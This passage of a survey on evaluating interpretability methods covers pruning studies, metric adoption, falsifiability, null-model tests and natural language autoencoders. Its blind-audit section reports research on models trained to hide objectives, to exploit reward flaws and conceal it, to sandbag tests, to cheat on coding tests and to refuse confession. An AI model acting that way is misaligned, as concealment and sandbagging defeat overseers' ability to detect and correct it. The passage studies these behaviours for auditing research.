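inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times. A person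 who wants to follow the computation has to deal with the number of neurons, and the percentage hides its growth.

They also questioned the figure for Goodfire's own model. The pruning had skipped one expert, which processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure.

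In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model and warned that the result might not carry over, because that model's routing depends much less on which token it receives. They also planned a labeling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

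testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the neuron results came from. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, or on a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt, and these are the cases in which people most need an explanation. The post also proposes a simple baseline: an explanation of a model's behavior should tell a reader more than the prompt does.

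In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. They selected neurons by their descriptions, by the passages that activate them most and by what they add to the output. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues had found roughly the same for SAEs on detection, but neurons are already part of the model and need no separate training.

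## Why some metrics were adopted and others dropped

Criticism alone has rarely ended a metric's use. Researchers still report AOPC and ROAR after years of objections, while GOAR, EVAL-X and causal scrubbing seem to have found few users. Literature reviews can show how often researchers use a metric but not why they chose it, so the reasons have to be inferred, mostly by comparing metrics that spread with those that did not.

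### What the reviews counted

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% supported the method only with examples, such as a few convincing heatmaps, while 58% used quantitative metrics and 22% included studies with people. The share relying on examples alone fell over the period.

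For their catalog of metrics, they added 49 papers that applied or evaluated existing methods, and listed the papers that used each metric. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) instead looked for papers up to January 2025 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the 362 they found into 41 groups of similar metrics.

| Type of metric | Papers using it, 2014–2020 (Nauta and colleagues) | Papers proposing a version, to January 2025 (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
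| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion or insertion in order of importance | 31 | 75 |
| Retraining | No separate entry | 10 |
| Weight randomization | 5 | 5 |
| Label randomization | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with human annotations or expectations | 62 | 69 |
| Constructed data with a known answer | 18 | 50 |

The groups don't match exactly. For example, the 75 papers on deletion include one-step tests such as ERASER's, which the first review lists separately.

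In both reviews, deletion is far more common than retraining or randomization. Timing explains part of the gap in the first column. Pixel flipping dates from 2015 and the randomization tests from 2018, so papers in that review had at most two years to adopt the randomization tests. The most common approach in the table, comparing explanations with what people expect, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

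The second column doesn't reliably show how popular a metric is. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded 204 papers after reading them in full because they used metrics without introducing any, and they warn that a short list doesn't make a metric unimportant. A long list may reflect dissatisfaction with earlier metrics, since the 75 papers on deletion include those that introduced ROAD and EVAL-X to correct earlier deletion tests. Only three of the ten retraining papers describe ROAR or a close variant. The other seven train a new model on the features that an explanation selected.

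*Position*, a 2026 paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, reviews more recent practice and argues for putting the foundations of explainability ahead of new methods. The researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, 17% proposed a new metric and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. These figures reflect what the papers claimed, not the quality of the work. The earlier review covered different conferences, so the drop in user studies from 22% to 11% may not be a real trend.

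### Low cost

Deletion tests need fairly little computation because they only run the existing network on altered inputs. Even so, Nauta and colleagues found that deleting features step by step took enough computation that some researchers tested only a few subsets, such as the top-ranked features. This is one of the few direct signs that computational demands changed how researchers measure explanations. Similarly, researchers mostly replaced OpenAI's original method for scoring sparse autoencoders with methods that need less computation.

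Needing little compute may help a metric spread, but it does not determine whether researchers adopt it. ROAR takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining, yet researchers were still using it in 2025, and ROAD, which takes far less, did not replace it.

### Ready software

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presented a software library for evaluating explanations. It had 27 metrics, while the libraries Captum, AIX360 and TorchRay had five between them. It later grew to more than 35, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software. Users can run pixel flipping with Quantus in a few lines of code. The published example turns deleted pixels black, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues warn that choices like this can strongly affect the results.

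Some evidence suggests that the Quantus library influences what researchers measure. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) chose its two faithfulness metrics from Quantus. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* sorted the metrics in the papers it reviewed into the library's six categories. Studies like these may not consider a metric at all if it is missing from the library.

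Quantus cannot be why deletion became popular, though, because all 31 papers in the first review appeared before Quantus did. Popularity may also affect which metrics Quantus includes, since programmers have good reason to include those that people already use. ROAR is again an exception. Its own critics call it widely used, but the sources given for Quantus's faithfulness metrics include the ROAD paper and not the ROAR paper.

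*Position* reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners that gives some support to the idea that convenience matters. Respondents could give several reasons for picking an explanation method, and 18 mentioned easy implementation or good documentation, 16 mentioned popularity and 10 mentioned rigorous research. These answers are only indirect evidence about metrics, because the question was about explanation methods. 15 of the 34 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and 8 had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

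### A single number that ranks methods

Of the 617 papers in the 2026 review, 77% proposed a new explanation method. Researchers who propose a method usually want to show that it beats earlier ones, and a metric that gives each method one score makes this easy. This probably helps explain why AOPC and the deletion and insertion scores were adopted.

Whether a metric ranks methods with a single score doesn't fully explain its adoption. The weight randomization test survived as a minimum requirement, which doesn't need a ranking. GOAR had little visible uptake even though it ranks methods with a single score.

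### Shared leaderboards

A leaderboard gives researchers a reason to report its metric even if they have doubts about it, because otherwise they can't compare their results with everyone else's. One example is Mueller and colleagues' circuit benchmark, MIB, which a 2025 competition used to compare new search methods.

Deletion tests were already common before public leaderboards and benchmarks such as *OpenXAI* and *M4* could help them spread. *OpenXAI*, a 2022 collection of 22 metrics, describes its leaderboards as the first public ones for explanation methods. *M4*, a benchmark for the faithfulness of attributions, followed in 2023.

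A shared benchmark does not necessarily change which metrics researchers rely on. Although SAEBench had shown the limits of the older scores for sparse autoencoders, researchers who argued for single neurons in 2026 still relied mainly on the same kinds of measurement. They had no obligation to use a benchmark designed for autoencoders, but its results gave them a reason to look beyond those measurements.

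### The standing of the laboratory

The automated description score is the clearest case in which an influential laboratory may have helped a metric spread. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed it for neurons, and researchers elsewhere adapted it for sparse autoencoders. OpenAI's reputation may have contributed little, however, because researchers also needed an alternative to reading thousands of latents by hand.

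A laboratory's backing is not enough to get a metric widely adopted. Redwood Research backed causal scrubbing, but few researchers elsewhere took it up. Shlegeris suspected that they avoided it partly because it makes explanations look bad. That does not always deter researchers, who kept using ROAR even though it also made popular methods look bad.

A laboratory can also help a metric get adopted by producing software. Wojciech Samek, one of the inventors of pixel flipping, is an author of the software library Quantus. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a group's reputation from that of its software.

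### Reviewers' expectations

None of these reviews recorded what referees asked authors to do, so the evidence of referees' influence is indirect. Their expectations may have helped the randomization test spread. A 2026 reporting checklist lists both original tests as necessary, and an author who expects a referee to agree has a reason to include them.

Only a small minority of papers at the leading conferences included user studies, although Dembinsky and colleagues call these the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help their users. Referees also accepted the 33% of papers that relied on examples alone, without any metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers may avoid user studies because the studies are slow and expensive, but describe this as anecdotal.

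### Demonstrated validity

Control tasks became a standard part of probing, and their validity and their convenience could each explain why. They exposed a real weakness in probe accuracy. But they also take little extra work, because researchers only have to train a second probe and can keep the accuracy score they already use.

GOAR is the clearest counterexample. It matched known answers much better than ROAR did, in a comparison that may have favored it, but it was not widely adopted.

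Researchers also continue to report metrics whose meaning is uncertain. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, compared how its faithfulness metrics ranked explanation methods. One metric correlated moderately with some of the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, but two did not correlate with any of the rest. Those two may still be valid, since they may measure something the others miss. But because the metrics rank methods differently, a paper's conclusions can depend on which ones it uses.

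### The advantage of being first

No single explanation fits every case, but most of the metrics that lasted were introduced early. Researchers who use an established metric can compare their results with those in older papers. They can't do this with a newer metric, even a better one, until many others have adopted it.

Dembinsky and colleagues recommend established metrics partly for this reason. The advice is sensible for a single paper, but if everyone follows it, an early metric can stay in use even after someone has proposed a better one. They also recommend combining several metrics and trying different settings, which would reduce the problem. This account is inferred from how the metrics have been used, and nobody has tested it on them. Causal scrubbing, one of the first general tests for detailed claims about a network's internals, is an exception.

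Being early also helps explain why control tasks succeeded where GOAR did not. Researchers can add a control to existing results without losing comparisons with earlier work, whereas a replacement metric requires them to give up those comparisons or run both tests.

### The main metrics in 2026

The table compares the metrics by the resources they require, their software, the strongest objection to each and their current use. The last column relies partly on examples from recent papers, because no single review has counted how often each of these metrics is used.

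| Metric | Cost | Software | Strongest objection | Present use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion curves, including AOPC | Low to moderate: one run per deletion step | Quantus | The replacement value can change the ranking | Common, in many versions |
| ROAR | High: new networks for each method and level | Not among the sources for Quantus's faithfulness metrics | It does not test the original network | Still in use, mainly for images |
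| Weight randomization | Low: new maps, but no training | Quantus | Random noise can pass | A minimum check |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Low: two extra runs per text | Part of the ERASER benchmark | A model can detect damaged text and raise its score | Common for text, with conflicting definitions |
| Selectivity of probes | Low: one extra probe | Ordinary probing code | The random tags still reward word identity | Standard |
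| Causal scrubbing | High: can grow exponentially with the hypothesis | Annoying to implement, according to Shlegeris | False hypotheses can pass, and middling scores are hard to interpret | Rare, mostly on toy models |
| Circuit faithfulness | Moderate: repeated runs with parts ablated | MIB | The score depends on the kind of ablation | Standard, increasingly with fixed settings |
| Description scores for latents and neurons | Moderate: a language model judges each description | SAEBench | Latents from random networks can score well | Common |

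The choice of metrics also depends on which explanations researchers study. In the 2026 review, 31% of papers dealt with concepts, including the features of sparse autoencoders, and 19% with the internal mechanisms of networks. Only 18% dealt with feature attributions and saliency maps, which most of the older metrics evaluate. The categories overlap, but these percentages suggest that the deletion curve could become less important to the field even if it remains the usual test for attributions.

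The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the best picture of what has become standard in research on internal mechanisms. Its account of probing covers control tasks, probe complexity and the erasure of information from activations, all of which began as objections to plain probe accuracy. Its account of circuits includes a separate step for causal verification. The survey argues for standardized evaluation and, rather than settling on an existing score for mechanistic claims in general, proposes its own framework, with five dimensions and a protocol for combining them. It still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

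## Whether current tests can refute an interpretability claim

Researchers can report a metric for years without rejecting any explanation because of it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers rarely stated a hypothesis precisely enough for any result to contradict it, and that this was a more basic problem than the field's choice of metrics.

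Leavitt and Morcos blamed this partly on pictures, because a vivid image can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the image is accurate. For example, researchers often illustrate a neuron by computing the input that should activate it most. For a neuron that responds to random static, this can produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it. Leavitt and Morcos also wanted more experiments with people, because the results of existing ones were discouraging. In one, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures, and in another the maps helped only slightly.

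### From a slogan to a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos showed how to sharpen a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves:

| Version | Hypothesis | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very weak | These neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, such neurons should exist | They could exist without being important |
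| Average | If selectivity is necessary for accuracy, ablating these neurons should lower accuracy | It can fail, but it has no rival to beat |
| Strong | Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so for more selective neurons. If the network relies on patterns spread over many neurons instead, ablating such a pattern should do more damage | See below |

The strong version is better mainly because two rival explanations predict different results. But both experiments remove something, so they test only whether the network needs it. Leavitt and Morcos wrote that the strong version also separates necessity from sufficiency, although they explained earlier in the paper that ablating single neurons cannot test sufficiency.

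### A scorecard for four kinds of method

In 2026, Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods on whether claims made with them are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They called a claim predictive if it lets researchers anticipate new behavior, such as which unfamiliar inputs will cause errors.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
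| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models make predictions from concepts that experts have labeled. They get a "yes" for falsifiability because a doctor can correct a concept the model has identified in an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes.

By Lee and colleagues' grades, no family of methods meets all three standards, but the grades are weakly supported. The paper gives no rule for telling a "maybe" from a "yes". Its best evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, including a case where a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The grades for attention and probing have much less support.

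The table's "no" for whether attention claims are falsifiable is hard to defend, because Jain and Wallace refuted the claim that a prediction must have come from the attention pattern in the heatmap. The grade makes more sense as a complaint that people publish heatmaps without making any such claim. Probing's "yes" for reproducibility is less reassuring than it looks, since probes also succeed reproducibly on untrained networks. The table leaves out circuits, for which researchers have written some of the most explicit pass-or-fail tests.

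Falsifiability is a property of claims, and the same method can support a vague claim or a precise one. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts claims by what would refute them. A calculation can refute the claim that a model's output depends only on certain concepts. A benchmark can refute the claim that some type of interpretable model cannot do a task. A study with people can refute the claim that a person can predict the model's behavior on new inputs.

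One study calculated how much the predictions of the language model Qwen2.5 depend on the reasoning it writes out next to its answers. The score is 0 if a prediction depends only on the information in the written reasoning, and 1 if it is completely independent of it. The scores were consistently above 0.8, which is strong evidence against treating the written reasoning as a full explanation, although the calculation covers only the effects of very small changes to the model's activity.

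### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. In 1,000 tests with a 5% threshold, chance alone will produce about 50 positive results.

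*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched each layer for directions in the activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network itself had never been trained.

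The paper concedes that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because it can use word information that survives the random layers, as in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. Sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and alignment maps have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

*The Dead Salmons* separates four ways an explanation can go wrong:

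- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the particular data, random seed or settings, or on running many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between quantity and claim:** for example, a researcher measures whether a probe can read a concept and concludes that the network computes it.

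### Testing against null models

The remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on null models, which are networks known to lack the mechanism in question. With B null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test therefore needs few null models, and most methods don't require training them.

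The researchers tried this on three probing tasks with 100 null models each. For sentiment, every layer of the real BERT clearly beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. The null models for this task kept the learned word embeddings but had random layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The real model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

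The sentiment result shows that beating random guessing was the wrong standard, because much of the probe's success came from the words themselves. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and a test can miss a real difference.

The choice of null model depends on the claim. To test whether one group of layers is responsible for a task, researchers can randomize only those layers. A random rotation of the activations keeps all their information but mixes it across neurons, so it suits claims about individual neurons. A partly trained copy can show whether a structure was present early in training.

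*The Dead Salmons* states that no dead-salmon results can remain after a comparison with fully randomized networks, which is too strong. With a 5% threshold, up to one random network in 20 will still pass, and more will pass if a researcher tests many layers and reports the best one. The larger limitation is that random networks help with only some of the four failures:

| Failure | Does a comparison with random networks catch it? |
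| --- | --- |
| Estimation error | Partly. It catches results that a random network would also give, but not an explanation that changes with the choice of data |
| Misspecification | No. A circuit that explains a third of a behavior may still do far better than any circuit in a random network |
| Non-identifiability | No. Two incompatible circuits can both beat the random networks |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | Partly. It catches information that was already in the input, but not information that the network has learned to encode and does not use |

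The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and gives a small example. A network's input is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help choose between them, because they are the same size.

An intervention can show which circuit is correct. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. This refutes the circuit with only B, which predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right one is hard in a large network, where a second pathway may become active only in some contexts.

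### Writing a claim that can fail

Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit includes attention heads that are supposed to copy a name to the output. Almost no experiment could refute the claim that one of these heads "helps with names". A more specific claim, which an experiment could refute, is that the head's output raises the logit of any name it attends to.

The table gives three tests of this claim. For each test, it lists a result that would refute the claim, an auxiliary assumption that someone could blame the result on instead, and a rule that the researcher can adopt before seeing the results to prevent that excuse.

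| Test | Refuting result | Possible excuse | Rule to fix in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use names from outside the original study | The attended name's logit does not rise | The model splits unusual names into several tokens | Use only names that are one token long |
| Insert the head's output from a sentence where it attended to "Anna" | Anna's logit does not rise | The inserted activation is abnormal in this sentence | Take it from a sentence with the same wording and word order |
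| Ablate the head | The attended name's logit does not fall | Backup heads took over | Hold the later heads fixed and measure only the head's direct effect |

The researcher also has to choose a pass mark, such as a rise in at least 90% of 200 new sentences, and a comparison group, such as the other heads in the model and the same head in a randomized copy. If half of the other heads also pass, passing is weak evidence about this one. Leaving out sentences on which the whole network gives the wrong name may be reasonable, but only if the researcher made that rule beforehand.

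An explanation offered after a failed prediction can still be correct, and Wang and colleagues did find backup heads in this network. But anyone who uses them to defend the claim should predict that the model's answer will get worse when the backup heads are ablated too. If it doesn't, the explanation has also failed.

Even if the claim passed all three tests, more than one description would still fit the results. The head might copy whichever name it attends to, or it might copy only names that occur once. Both descriptions predict the same results on the usual sentences, because there the head attends to the name that occurs once. A researcher can separate them by forcing the head to attend to the repeated name. If that name's logit rises, the first description is correct.

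After many published findings failed to replicate, psychologists began publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. *The Dead Salmons* recommends the same practice for interpretability, except in exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

### Blind audits

A blind audit tests whether a tool helps someone discover a fact about a model. One group trains a hidden objective or habit into the model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

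That count does not measure how much the interpretability tools contributed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that auditors of this model who had earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, could not find the root cause without access to the training data.

Audits by people are also hard to repeat, because the auditors know the answer afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an audit for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The audit had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the underperforming models. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising, but researchers tried them only after they knew which models were underperforming. The paper does not count these results as strong evidence that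 the tools would have worked in the blind audit.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start each audit without knowing the answer. They gave each of 14 hidden behaviors to four models, for 56 models in all. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

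With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools did not look inside the model. They used a second AI system to write many varied prompts, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the activations gave mixed results:

- They helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. There, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.
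- With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 points.
- Steering the model toward honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because the model often admitted to faults it did not have and the agent investigated them.

Conversation alone is the baseline here, as a null model is for a probe. Without it, a 46.9% success rate might seem to show that the interpretability tools had found nearly half of the hidden behaviors.

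A failed audit can refute the claim that a tool helps a particular auditor with particular models, but it is weaker evidence about whether the tool's descriptions of the network are correct. For example, one model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder gave the auditing agent a relevant clue by finding features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior. In a model that opposed AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful audits from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, while two of the tools that only wrote prompts reached 15 of 16.

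Success with planted behaviors may not carry over to ordinary models either. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behavior added by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same general method and states that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors will help with natural ones.

### Explanations that only have to identify

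Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes activations in English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The score is

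fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If the two errors are 0.3 and 1, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) scored between 0.6 and 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement, described activations as encoding the thoughts of its model Claude.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this score cannot refute a false explanation. Suppose an activation is described as responding to apologetic words such as "sorry" and representing a decision to break bad news gently. The first half of the description may be enough to recover the activation. If so, the second half could be false or missing without changing the score.

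The paper contrasts the reconstruction score with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers had proposed that the model first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". They replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, and it answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have been evidence against the explanation, whereas no reconstruction score could be.

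*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this criticism. Before its main training, an NLA learns from Claude's descriptions of texts. The experimenters instead asked Claude for false descriptions and used them to train an NLA on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements about the text were implausible.

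The normal NLA was not much better, since only 7.6% of its statements were plausible by the end of training. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower reconstruction score (0.61), but it was right about a text's theme 64% of the time and about details 24% of the time. So an NLA with a higher reconstruction score is not necessarily more truthful.

Part of the reason may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of the description about the last word scored 0.67. Training for a higher score does constrain the wording somewhat, however. When the experimenters had Claude end every description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence almost at once, because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

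Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked each of their main examples by means other than the score. In one, the NLA's explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The critics reply that this shows only that the words identify a state that affects the output. That reply seems too demanding for the rhyme, because the proposed plan predicted a specific change that might not have happened.

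The criticism is stronger for claims about what a model believes. More NLA descriptions mention being tested when Claude is being tested, and fewer do when researchers make the test more realistic. But a state that represented only how artificial the prompt looked would produce the same pattern. The critics point out that people most want NLAs to detect hidden beliefs and objectives, and that for a model in normal use there are no known correct answers to check the descriptions against.

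Blind audits offer some independent evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with NLAs were better than agents without them at finding why the model from Marks and colleagues misbehaved, and could succeed without access to its training data. The website Noqta reports success rates of 12% to 15% with NLAs and under 3% for the baselines. By those figures, even the agents with NLAs failed in most audits.

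The critics propose publishing the two parts of an NLA description separately. The reconstruction score could serve as evidence for the part that identifies the activation. The part about what the activation does would count as a hypothesis until it had passed an intervention test. A researcher could edit that second part and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported that part. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether the model's behavior changes as predicted.

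### Refuting a claim, a method or a research program

The clearest refutations concern single claims. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict text and found a neuron in it that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest ablated that neuron, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. This refuted the claim that the network depended on the neuron to detect sentiment, though the neuron may still track sentiment.

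Refuting a method is harder because a method involves many claims. Guided backpropagation failed the randomization test in 2018, and Leavitt and Morcos cited such failures as a major reason to distrust saliency maps. Yona and Greenfeld then found tasks on which guided backpropagation's maps did depend on what the network had learned. But the assumption that a convincing map of an ordinary photograph must reflect the network's training is still refuted. Similarly, the experiment with false descriptions refuted the claim that a high reconstruction score is evidence that an NLA's description is true, but left open whether NLAs are useful for suggesting hypotheses.

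Leavitt and Morcos came close to arguing against all research that tries to understand networks through single neurons. In earlier experiments, they had trained networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from responding selectively to one class of input. The networks mostly performed as well as they did without the penalty, and some performed better. They suggested that selective neurons might be a distraction and that researchers should study patterns across many neurons.

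But a network that can learn to work without selective neurons may still use them when it has them. In 2026, several groups returned to studying single neurons, using new evidence, mostly from language models, and different measures of what a neuron does. The research program had survived because its supporters could drop the claim about class selectivity and keep its other claims.

Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders comes closest to being a refuted research program. The team made this work a lower priority after their prediction about unfamiliar data mostly failed. Other laboratories saw the same results and kept training sparse autoencoders.
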